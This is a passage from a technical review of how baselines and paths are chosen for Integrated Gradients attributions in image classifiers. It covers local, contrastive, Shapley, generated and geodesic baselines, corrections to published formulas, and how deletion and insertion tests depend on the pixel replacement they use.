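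and is 0 otherwise. The inputs $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$ follow the same rule, in which $x_1$ counts three times as much as $x_2$. But IG from $(0, 0)$ gives them attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 in one case and 10 and 6 in the other, because part of each path follows the other rule. Yang and colleagues call this misleading and want the baseline to come from the region that shares the input's rule.

That makes the gradients 3 and 1 along the whole path, but IG still multiplies them by the pixel differences. For the input $(1.5, 1.5)$, the baseline $(1.1, 1.4)$ gives attributions of 1.2 and 0.1, while $(1.4, 1.1)$ gives 0.3 and 0.4. Both baselines are in the right region, but switching between them changes which variable appears to matter more. Yang and colleagues drop the difference from their proof, arguing that the two points are neighbours.

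In a real network they can't find these regions exactly, so they use the logits as a guide:

1. Run all training images through the network and group them by their logits, into nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
2. Divide each cluster into smaller ones and take the image nearest the centre of each.
3. Find the cluster that the input belongs to and average over its representative images, weighting each by the share of images it stands for.

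"Local" therefore means similar in the network's output. Two photographs with similar logits can differ at every pixel, and the path between them is a cross-fade that may pass through many regions. With seven or nine clusters for 1,000 classes, each cluster covers more than 100 classes on average. The attribution therefore roughly explains why the network scores this image differently from others with broadly similar logits.

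The evaluation used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 20 gradients per image for each path method. Higher scores are better on the insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels first, and lower scores are better on the deletion test, which removes them first.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
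| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG, all-zero baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Local Path Integration beat EG in every column, although the margin in deletion was tiny. Plain gradients did far better than Local Path Integration in the deletion test on ResNet-34, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms all related methods. Their finding that five local baselines beat 20 random ones on a score that combines the two tests is more convincing.

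### Baselines from the opposite class

For microscope slides of tissue, Vu and colleagues chose baselines that the network should treat differently from the input. They rejected an all-zero baseline because zero may be meaningful in the extracted features, and the dataset mean because it is biased towards the most common class. To explain a tumour slide, they pooled equal numbers of patches from 30 slides without tumours, so the question became what separates the tumour slide from healthy tissue. Hentschel would call this a contextual question because it builds knowledge of the classes into the comparison.

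Their method, Contrastive Integrated Gradients, also changes the output that it explains. (Both it and canonical IG go by the abbreviation CIG.) The attributions add up to the squared distance between the two lists of logits,

$$\sum_i A_i(x) = \|S(x) - S(x')\|^2 .$$

This total is never negative, and it measures how far the network's output moved without saying towards which class.

On slides of lymph nodes, contrastive IG scored 0.950 with CLAM, a standard classifier, while ordinary IG and EG both scored 0.891. The score measures how soon the correct label appears as the highest-ranked patches of the slide replace patches from the opposite class. All the path methods used the same opposite-class baselines, so contrastive IG's lead must come from the new output.

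Plain gradients use no baseline, so comparing them with IG is more informative about the baselines. Plain gradients scored 0.893, slightly above IG. On one type of kidney cancer, IG scored 0.093 and a random ranking scored 0.092. Opposite-class baselines therefore gave ordinary IG no measurable advantage there, even though the test itself starts from opposite-class patches.

### Baselines made from parts of the input

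Shapley Integrated Gradients (SIG), by Liu and colleagues, uses partly erased copies of the input as baselines. It divides the image into patches and treats each as a player in a cooperative game. Each baseline shows some of the patches and fills the rest with a default value. SIG averages IG over many such baselines to estimate what the missing patches add to the visible ones.

The aim is to approximate Shapley values, which average a player's effect over coalitions of every size. With $N$ patches, the Shapley weight of a single coalition of $k$ patches is

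$$w(k) = \frac{k!\,(N - k - 1)!}{N!}.$$

There are $\binom{N-1}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$ without a given patch, so together they have a weight of $1/N$, whatever the size. A correct sampler would therefore choose all sizes equally often. Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm instead chooses size $k$ with a probability proportional to $w(k)$. With 16 patches, about 93% of the baselines would then show either no patches or all but one. A baseline with no patches is the default image, as in ordinary IG, and a baseline with all but one can give attributions only to the missing patch. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, SIG rarely used the intermediate coalitions that distinguish Shapley values from IG.

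Even with correct sampling, a patch gets zero attribution when it is already visible in the baseline, which happens in nearly half of the draws. Liu and colleagues aim only for the relative sizes of the Shapley values, because they think people usually care more about relative than absolute contributions. They acknowledge that IG only approximates the effect of adding one patch. Pixels that match the default value still get zero attribution, and patches filled with that value look unlike anything in a photograph.

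In a simulated maze, Liu and colleagues found that SIG closely followed the distribution of the true Shapley values. They also report that SIG gave more accurate and more consistent explanations on several image tasks.

### Weights that reward a good explanation

Weighted Integrated Gradients scores how well each candidate baseline suits the particular input, without using labels, and uses these fitness scores to select and weight the baselines. The attributions account for the difference between the model's output and the weighted mean of the baselines' outputs. Because the weights change with the input, attributions for two images may be measured against different reference outputs. In the reported experiments, the method improves on EG by up to 36% on convolutional networks and transformers, but evaluating the candidates takes extra computation.

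Weighting baselines by a fitness score can be circular. If the score resembles the test later used to evaluate the explanation, the weights favour baselines that do well on that test. For example, if 20 baselines produce equally good maps whose test scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. A user could mistake the top-scoring map for a better explanation.

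The developers respond with a probabilistic argument that fitter baselines should get more weight. They assume that a baseline's fitness rises, on average, with how informative it is. A critic would question that assumption, and a high score on a related test can't settle whether it holds. A stronger reply would be to choose the weights by one criterion and judge the maps by an unrelated one, ideally on a model whose correct attributions are known.

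A milder form of the problem affects Local Path Integration. Yang and colleagues chose the number of clusters empirically and plotted its effect on the score using the same ImageNet validation images as their main results. By their account, the scores changed little with the number of clusters, which suggests that tuning explains only a small part of the method's lead.

Canonical IG computes its weights from the network's outputs alone, so it cannot favour maps that do well on a test. Because the weighting enforces neutrality, a mean gap of zero confirms that the correction worked but is not evidence that the attributions are right.

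## Generating on-manifold baselines and paths

Real photographs differ from the input in far more than the evidence for its class, however carefully a user weights them. A generative model, which produces new images that resemble its training data, can create a closer baseline by editing the input until the classifier's score for the class disappears, while leaving the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. IG then starts from this edited copy, called the counterfactual baseline. Other methods keep the baseline and replace the straight path with a curved one.

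### Editing the evidence out of a picture

A common generator is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. A small change to the code usually gives another plausible picture, whereas a small change to the pixels can give an adversarial example. The procedure has five steps:

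1. Encode the input $x$ as a latent code $z$.
2. Change $z$ slightly, in a direction that lowers the classifier's score for the class.
3. Decode the new code into an image $x'$.
4. Check the classifier's prediction for $x'$, and return to step 2 if the score is still too high.
5. Compute IG from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$.

The edit has to remove the evidence without turning the picture into a different one. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, combine the two aims in a single quantity to minimise:

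$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x) = f(\tilde x) + \lambda\, s(x, \tilde x),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score and $s$ measures how different the two images look to a person. If $\lambda$ is too large, some of the evidence stays in the picture. If it is too small, the edit may change things that have nothing to do with the class.

Their generator splits an image into a code for its content, typically 512 numbers, and a noise map that holds small details such as the arrangement of hairs. They leave the noise map unchanged, move the content code various distances along one direction, and keep the image with the lowest loss. They report that a direction found from a single image can reverse a classifier's decisions across a whole dataset.

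### Why a blank scan can look diseased

The most detailed study of counterfactual baselines, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), uses medical images, where every intensity can have a clinical meaning. The images are recordings from manometry, in which a catheter measures pressure in the oesophagus during a swallow. Several disorders appear in these pressure maps as weak or missing contractions, so low values indicate disease. An all-zero baseline therefore resembles a swallow with no contraction. It also matches the input where the disease shows, so the pixel difference $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes there.

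Chest X-rays raise a similar problem. In a pneumothorax, air collects around a collapsed lung, and the X-ray may show a dark region and no visible lung boundary. A black baseline hides the dark region. Heavy blurring can remove the boundary even from a healthy lung, so a blurred baseline may show the same sign of disease as the input.

Geiger and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a baseline, which they call semantic missingness. The logit for the disease should be near zero, the image should be a plausible scan, and it should be close to the input. A scan of the same patient without the disease would come close to meeting all three.

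They prove two results about a perfect counterfactual $x^*$. If $x^*$ differs from the input only at the diseased pixels, only those pixels can receive an attribution, which follows directly from the pixel difference. The second result covers imperfect baselines. For any baseline $b$,

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x, b) - \mathrm{IG}(x, x^*)\| \le \left(\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x - x^*\| + G\right) \|b - x^*\|,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change and $G$ is the largest gradient on the paths. A baseline closer to $x^*$ thus has a smaller worst-case error, although its actual error could still be larger. The result also takes for granted that the map from $x^*$ is the correct one.

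To test the relationship, they drew tumour-shaped objects into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. The untouched version of each altered scan served as its exact counterfactual. As they moved the baseline from the untouched scan through the generated copies to an all-zero image, the attribution maps agreed less and less with the tumour's position.

### Two ways to make a healthy copy

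Geiger and colleagues' first generator is a VAE. They start from the input's latent code and follow the classifier's gradient towards the "normal" class, stopping when that class's probability reaches 0.99 or after 50 iterations. Their formula includes a similarity term, but they set its weight to zero and rely on the starting point and early stop to keep the baseline similar to the input. The classifier is confident that this baseline is healthy, so it is not neutral by the equal-probability standard. The attribution map shows what separates the diseased scan from a healthy version of it.

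The second generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Geiger and colleagues add enough noise to the scan to hide detail but not the overall structure, then remove it in steps that steer the image towards the healthy class. This method doesn't use the classifier, so it can't exploit the classifier's weaknesses, but the classifier may still detect disease in the result. A final step blends weakly changed regions back towards the input, which lowers their attributions regardless of their gradients.

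On one graphics processor, training took about half an hour to an hour for each VAE and 11 to 41 hours for each diffusion model. Once trained, the models took at most about 2.5 seconds on average to make a baseline.

### What the medical study found

The evaluation used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans with tumours, each with an outline of the diseased region. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside this outline, so lower is better. The last row uses the size of the pixel difference as the attribution map, without gradients.

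| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| EG, 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| EG, 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
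| Diffusion copy | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| VAE copy | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| VAE copy, pixel difference only | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The generated copies did best on manometry and brain scans. On chest X-rays, the diffusion copy did best, but a blurred input slightly beat the VAE copy. A second score, which is higher when a map ranks outlined pixels first, rose from 0.19 with zeros to 0.32 with the VAE copy on manometry, and from 0.39 to 0.45 on brain scans. On chest X-rays, the best generated baseline only matched an all-ones image, at 0.15, and 85% of the attribution from the diffusion copy lay outside the outline, so these maps are still imprecise despite the improvement.

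The rows for healthy images show results for baselines drawn from normal-class scans, which don't require a generator. These helped little, and restricting EG to healthy images changed its score by at most 0.01. The generated copies therefore seem to do better because they match the patient's anatomy, whereas a healthy scan from someone else introduces different ribs or a different skull. On brain scans, all three healthy-image baselines did worse than plain zeros. The tumours mostly appear bright, so a black baseline does not hide them.

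The last row shows that the edits were imperfect. On chest X-rays, 97% of the pixel change made by the VAE lay outside the diseased region. IG reduced this share to 88% because it multiplies each change by the classifier's gradients. In Eckstein and colleagues' experiments on digits and simple shapes, subtracting the two images worked as well as IG, but the medical results show that this depends on the edit changing little outside the relevant region.

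These scores measure how closely a map matches medical outlines. If the classifier relied on some other part of the scan, an accurate map would score badly.

### Latent integrated gradients

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers et al., 2022) uses edited medical images as baselines. It trains a generator that takes two codes, $z_1$ for anatomy and $z_2$ for disease, so that $z_2 = 0$ always gives a healthy image. A fixed classifier supplies feedback during training, so the disease code captures what that classifier responds to. To explain a real scan, the method searches for the codes whose generated image best matches the scan's pixels and the classifier's prediction for it. Setting $z_2$ to zero then gives a healthy version with the same anatomy.

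Their path also runs through the generator. The intermediate images are $\gamma(\alpha) = G(z_1, \alpha z_2)$, in which the disease gradually appears while the anatomy stays fixed. This avoids the double exposures of a straight path between two different scans. They call the method latent integrated gradients (LIG) and define it as

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i = \big[G(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1, 0)\big]_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

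This copies the form of ordinary IG, with the total pixel difference in front of the average gradient. On a curved path, however, a pixel can change quickly at one point and slowly at another. The correct path integral multiplies each gradient by the pixel's rate of change at that point:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

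For example, the output of $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ rises by 1 along the path $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$.

| | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIG formula | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Correct path integral | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The published formula therefore breaks completeness. The missing part is the sum over pixels of the covariance, along the path, between the pixel's gradient and the pixel's rate of change. It is zero when every pixel changes at a constant rate, as on a straight path, but nothing ensures this for a path produced by a deep generator. Multiplying each gradient by the small step between neighbouring images and adding up the results fixes the problem. Dravid and colleagues do not claim completeness for LIG, but a user who knows the property from IG might assume it. Sobieski and Biecek restate LIG with the same factor in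 front.

Even with the correct integral, the attributions would explain the generated copy of the scan instead of the scan itself. Copies of unusually zoomed-in images captured some structure but missed many details. The classifier was right on 99.2% of generated brain images but only 85.2% of real ones, so the generator may produce clearer signs of disease than real scans show.

On brain scans, LIG gave a non-zero attribution to about a fifth as many pixels as IG did with a black baseline. Dravid and colleagues count this as better localisation, but a method can highlight fewer pixels and still highlight the wrong ones. Geiger and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish whether LIG localises better, because their version uses a straight pixel path between two decoded images. This restores completeness for the decoded pair but removes the curved path that defines LIG.

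### Letting the classifier choose the path

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues choose the path using the classifier's own gradients instead of a generator. They argue that much of the noise in IG maps comes from steep gradients at irrelevant pixels along the straight-line path. Guided IG starts at the baseline and, at each step, looks at the pixels that have not yet reached their final value and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients towards the input. It integrates the gradients along this path, so completeness holds.

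A pixel that already has the baseline's value never moves, so Guided IG, like ordinary IG, gives it zero attribution. Guided IG's attributions can also change greatly when the baseline changes slightly. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0.01, 0)$, the gradient is initially 0 for $x_1$ and 0.01 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ moves first. It reaches 1 without changing the output, and $x_2$ then receives all the attribution. With the baseline $(0, 0.01)$, $x_1$ receives all of it instead. Ordinary IG gives each variable about half in both cases.

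Kapishnikov and colleagues' method can force the path to cross the straight line at evenly spaced anchor points, which keeps it from straying. With 20 anchors, the attributions in the example become about 0.47 and 0.53. The table compares the methods by how well their maps separate the pixels that people marked as relevant from the rest, where a score of 0.5 is chance level. All the methods that need a baseline use a black image.

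| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did best on ordinary photographs but fell below a simple edge detector on photographs of the retina. With 20 anchors, it beat IG on all three datasets. The baseline still mattered, since replacing the black one with two random ones lowered the retina score from 0.863 to 0.792.

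Geiger and colleagues also included Guided IG in their comparison, but all nine of its average scores are identical to those of IG with an all-zero baseline. Their implementation may have barely changed the path, so these scores are weak evidence about the method.

Blur IG, by Shawn Xu and colleagues, starts with a completely blurred copy of the input image and gradually brings it into focus. Its halfway image is an ordinary out-of-focus picture, whereas the halfway image on a straight path would be a blend of the blurred and sharp versions. A pixel can receive credit even if it starts and ends at the same value, because it may change in between. The user does not choose a baseline, but the blurred starting image still acts as one and has the picture's average colour. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that the blurring can lose fine detail.

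*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* follows a similar order without blurring. It uses singular value decomposition to split an image into patterns ranked by strength, then adds the strongest first. The 2026 paper reports better scores than IG with almost no extra computation.

### IG2

Zhuo and Ge's method, IG2, constructs the baseline and the path together. It starts with the input and a reference image from another class, then uses gradient descent to change the input's pixels so that the network's internal representation of the image moves closer to that of the reference. The intermediate images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. IG2 multiplies the gradient of the prediction by the steps taken, so it approximately satisfies completeness when the steps are small.

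IG2 doesn't use the reference image's pixels directly, which avoids copying that image into the attribution map. But it has no generator to keep the edited image plausible, and changing pixels by gradient descent to imitate another image's representation can also produce an adversarial example. Zhuo and Ge instead see the counterfactual gradient as highlighting the features that distinguish the two classes, and they report better attributions than earlier methods on six kinds of data, including ImageNet and handwritten digits.

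The medical study found the opposite. IG2 placed 88% of its attribution outside the outline on manometry, 96% on chest X-rays and 91% on brain scans, worse than IG from zeros on all three. Geiger and colleagues used their own implementation of IG2, a rival to their method, so the result is a reason for caution but not conclusive.

### Geodesic paths

A geodesic is the shortest route between two points on a curved surface, like an aircraft's route over the globe. Zaher and colleagues look for such routes among the images that a VAE can produce. If $g$ is the decoder and $\gamma$ a path of latent codes, they minimise the length of the resulting path through pixel space:

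$$\text{length} = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d\, g(\gamma(t))}{dt} \right\| dt .$$

The resulting sequence of decoded images changes as little as possible in total. The method integrates the classifier's gradients along this sequence with the correct path formula, so completeness holds between the two decoded end images.

Infidelity measures how badly attributions predict the change in output when the input changes. This manifold IG reduced it from 7.65 for IG to 1.86 on photographs of pets, and from 15.26 to 3.46 on flowers. Its maps also changed less when images were altered to manipulate IG's maps. For one of the pet classifiers, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for IG.

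Three features of the set-up limit what we can conclude from these gains. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions, so the results may not carry over to a network trained on ordinary photographs. The attacks targeted IG, and encoding an altered image with the VAE can remove part of the alteration. Zaher and colleagues also added black and white images to the VAE's training data because it could not reproduce black and white baselines. The learned manifold therefore includes a black image even though the original photographs include none.

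Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, use "geodesic" in a different sense. They measure distance by how much the classifier's output changes, so the shortest path avoids steep regions of the classifier. This definition doesn't use training images, and the path can leave the data manifold. In their main example, IG with a black baseline ignores black jets in a photograph, while their method highlights them. Black pixels can receive attribution because they can brighten along a curved path and return to black, but the amount then depends on the route. In flat regions of the classifier, every route has zero length, so many paths count as shortest.

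They also want to rule out cancellation between positive and negative attributions. Their axiom requires the sizes of the attributions to add up to the size of the change in output:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

Salek and Enguehard present a theorem that the sizes of a path's attributions add up to the size of the change in output exactly when the path is a geodesic under their distance measure. A linear function shows that the theorem cannot hold in general. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(3, 1)$, every path gives attributions of 3 and −1. Their sizes add up to 4, but the output rises by only 2. The second variable is evidence against the prediction, and a method that could not show this would be misleading. On photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, Salek and Enguehard report that their method scores better than existing methods in tests that mask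 the highest-ranked pixels.

### What a generator costs

A generator's errors carry over into the explanation. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which explains models of genetic data, notes that any method that follows a learned manifold is limited by the quality of the generative model. Its own method avoids modelling the data distribution. In medicine, a generator's biases matter as much as its blurriness. For example, if most healthy scans in the training data came from young patients, a "healthy" copy might also look younger, and the attribution would then credit signs of age as signs of disease. Averaging over 50 generated copies does not remove a bias they all have, and in the medical study it changed the share of attribution outside the outline by at most 0.02.

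An edit can also change the classifier's answer without removing the disease. The decoder makes this harder, but classifier-guided editing still favors any change that lowers the score. Geiger and colleagues checked their copies by measuring how far they were from real healthy scans in the classifier's internal features. The VAE copies closed about 78% of the gap between diseased and healthy brain scans, but only 7% on chest X-rays. An adversarial edit would also shift these features, so a small distance would not prove that a doctor would call the copy healthy. The diffusion model works independently of the classifier, which gives better protection against such edits. Its copies closed 35% of the gap on brain scans and 17% on chest X-rays.

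Features that the edit leaves unchanged receive no credit on a straight path. Suppose a classifier's output is $0.4\,l + 0.6\,m$, where $l$ is 1 if the lung shows a lesion and $m$ is 1 if the X-ray carries a particular hospital's marker. For a scan with both, a baseline with neither gives the lesion 0.4 and the marker 0.6. If the generator removes the lesion but keeps the marker, the lesion still gets 0.4 and the marker gets nothing. The map would look medically convincing while omitting the classifier's main source of evidence. Running the classifier on the edited scan can reveal the problem, because the output would still be 0.6.

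Finally, each input has its own baseline, which makes maps harder to compare. Two scans may both have a disease probability of 0.95, but if their edited copies have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.35, the attributions add up to 0.94 for one scan and 0.60 for the other. Stopping every edit at the same probability makes the totals comparable, but the edits may still remove different kinds of evidence. To compare two such maps, a reader needs to see both baseline images and the classifier's outputs for them.

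## How baseline choices are tested

Nobody has a correct attribution map for a photograph, so a baseline cannot be tested by comparing its map with the correct one. Even complete knowledge of the function is not enough to determine a single correct map. For the two-pixel function $x_1(1 - x_2)$, black and white baselines gave opposite integrated gradients (IG) maps, and both were exact. Tests therefore check whether a map has some other property that a good map should have, such as ranking first the pixels whose removal changes the output most.

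### Judging maps by eye

The simplest test is to look at the maps and prefer the baseline that best highlights the object. This assumes that the network recognises the object the way a person does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how this assumption can fail, using altered MNIST digits. Each image has a patch in the top left corner with intensity $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit, so the patch is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images classified over 99% of them correctly.

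The Distill article compares two maps for this network. One comes from a smoothed edge detector, which does not use the network at all, yet it traces the digit and looks like a sensible explanation. The other comes from expected gradients (EG) with training images as baselines, and it highlights the corner. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so the EG map was the accurate one, even though it looks less convincing.

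Some tests automate the visual judgement by checking whether the highest attributions fall inside a hand-drawn box or outline. Sarpong and Commey object that using such tests confuses plausibility (agreement with people) with faithfulness (agreement with the model). If the box were drawn around each altered digit, the edge detector would pass the test and EG would fail it.

With a planted shortcut like this corner patch, researchers know roughly what a correct attribution should highlight. The article compares EG only with the edge detector, but the same images could also be used to compare baselines. IG must miss the patch on every 0 with a black baseline, because the patch is black there, and on every 9 with a white baseline, because the patch is white. EG can find the patch even on a 4, where it is close to the average grey. If the network uses the patch, its score for "4" rises when a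 darker patch brightens to that grey and also when a lighter one darkens to it, so darker and lighter baselines both tend to give the patch positive credit.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text classifiers, in which researchers plant words that give away the label, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attributions rank those words near the top. However, the planted shortcut has to resemble the problem the user is looking for. A baseline that works well for a bright patch in a corner may still do badly when the evidence is the texture of an animal's fur.

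### Deletion and insertion

When researchers cannot plant a shortcut, they usually turn to ablation tests, which measure how the output changes as pixels disappear. The most common one, deletion, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attributions, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixel, or a small group of pixels, with some other value.
3. Record the network's output for the class, then replace the next pixels, until none of the original image is left.
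4. Average the recorded outputs. A lower average is better, because it means that the map put the most important pixels first.

Insertion instead starts with an image in which every pixel has its replacement value and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here a higher average is better.

Both tests need replacement values, so they need their own baseline, which can miss the same features as a baseline for IG. Suppose a network recognises a killer whale by its black back. If the test replaces pixels with black, deleting the back changes nothing. A map that correctly ranks the back first would then score badly, while the map from a black baseline, which assigns the back no attribution, would not be penalised for omitting it.

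The Distill article used deletion for an early comparison of IG baselines in 2020. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 images that Inception V4 classified correctly, using 500 samples per method, and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either mean or blurred values. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred values.

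A pixel's neighbours reveal much about its original value, so the article also includes a test that removes a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same in this test, and only slightly better than a random map. The article suggests this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, where a random map's centre of mass also lies.

The article advises against reading too much into these results. A constant baseline needs fewer samples to converge than a random one, so comparing them at 500 samples each may not be fair. The article also leaves to future work whether the uniform baseline would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

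### The replacement can decide the winner

For a linear model, there is a clear answer. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i (x_i - r_i),$$

whatever the other pixels are. A pixel replaced early stays replaced in all later steps, so the average output is lowest when the largest drops come first. The best possible ranking is therefore by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the IG attribution from the baseline $r$. The winner of the deletion test is the baseline that matches the replacement.

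The table shows this for the earlier three-pixel model, with weights 2, 1 and −1 and input $(0.9, 0.1, 0.5)$. Each entry is the model's average output over the three deletion steps, so lower is better within a column.

| Baseline for IG | Replace with black | Replace with white | Replace with mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **−0.30** | 2.03 | 0.87 |
| White | 0.67 | **1.33** | 1.00 |
| Mid-grey | −0.10 | 1.57 | **0.73** |

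Each baseline scores best when the test replaces pixels with that baseline's colour. The model, input and attribution method stay the same, so the test shows only which baseline resembles the replacement.

*Back to the Baseline* makes the same point by comparing different attribution methods. It proves that for a linear model with black replacement, the optimal methods include IG from black, the gradient multiplied by the input, and occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the drop in output. The paper concludes that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. Adding this noise to pixel $i$ changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. This change doesn't depend on the pixel's value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights.

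The printed proof reverses the correct order. The noise brightens pixels on average, so the output falls fastest if the pixels with the most negative weights come first, but a gradient ranking puts them last. The main conclusion still holds, because the ranking that works best with black replacement differs from the one that works best with added noise.

The linear result may also explain the 2020 comparison. In a linear model, EG with training images gives the same attributions as IG from the mean image, the baseline that matches mean replacement. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which is close to the mean colour of ImageNet. A matching effect would therefore favour the baselines that did well, including the blurred baseline in the blurred test. Inception V4 is far from linear, so part of these baselines' lead may be real, but the tests can't separate that part from the advantage of matching.

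Other scores have the same dependence. For a map $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the image, the infidelity score that Zaher and colleagues used is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i I_i \phi_i - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Each $\phi_i$ here is an effect per unit of change, such as an IG attribution divided by the pixel difference. If the change always turns the input into the same image $r$, then $I = x - r$, and completeness makes the infidelity zero for IG from the baseline $r$. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of random changes as the main limitation of this score.

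*BEE* (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation) uses this dependence. It learns a mixture of baseline distributions that does well on the test the user chooses, draws many baselines from it, and keeps the attribution map with the best score. It reports better results than earlier methods on a range of tests. This is a reasonable way to get a high score, but the score then measures how well the baseline suits the test, so it is not independent evidence that the baseline represents absence correctly.

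### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

To measure the effect in real networks, *Back to the Baseline* applied over 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using more than 2,000 validation images. It repeated the deletion test with different replacements, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. A user could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that ranks it highly.

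The full study covers 11 replacement schemes: five single colours, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two that treat the image as a sum of waves and scramble either the waves' strengths or their positions.

These experiments compare different attribution methods, so they are only indirect evidence about the choice of a baseline for IG. But if the replacement can change the ranking of methods as different as occlusion and plain gradients, there is little reason to trust the resulting ranking of IG versions that differ only in their baseline. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared baselines directly on tabular data and found that the baseline could change attribution quality dramatically and that no baseline was best everywhere.

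Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion over 14,000 explanations of ResNet50, but *Back to the Baseline* argues that this stability is not a good reason to prefer it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which is far out-of-distribution (OOD). The methods that score best are those that bring the image close to the training data in the fewest steps, and which methods do so depends less on the replacement. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from OOD images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

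In a test of 6,000 explanations with nine replacement schemes, deletion rankings for a vision transformer (ViT) were as unreliable as those for ResNet50, and insertion rankings were somewhat less stable.

Symmetric relevance gain is meant to repair the scores by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Its developers found that this made the rankings more stable. *Back to the Baseline* tested it with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement schemes and found that the rankings still changed. It attributes the different result to the earlier tests, which didn't include replacements that remove much information. Subtracting the scores can't help in a linear model, because the same ranking of features is optimal for both scores and therefore for their difference.

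Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, not the size of their attributions. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a score that also uses the sizes, and reports that this score is 1.6 times less sensitive to changes in the replacement. A score that depends less on the replacement is easier to reproduce, but it may still consistently give the wrong map the better result.

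### Removing information without leaving the data

*Back to the Baseline* requires a good replacement to remove the evidence from the pixels it covers without making the image too unlike the training data. The paper measures removal by how far the network's logits shrink as the replacement covers more of the image. It measures how out-of-distribution the altered image is by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features.

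None of the standard schemes both removed enough information and kept the image close enough to the training data. Those that removed more information, leaving less of the object recognisable, also pushed the image further from the training data.

The study also gave a ResNet50 eight images made entirely of replacement pixels. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class. In a deletion test, the output for that class may therefore rise as more of the picture is replaced. Several of these images, such as black and noise, are also common baselines for IG, which is a reason to check the network's output for a baseline before using it.

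A generative model can fill in the removed regions to keep the altered image realistic. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* does this with diffusion models, so that the network receives coherent images throughout the test. The paper argues that the usual replacements distort the network's behaviour and so make the scores unreliable.

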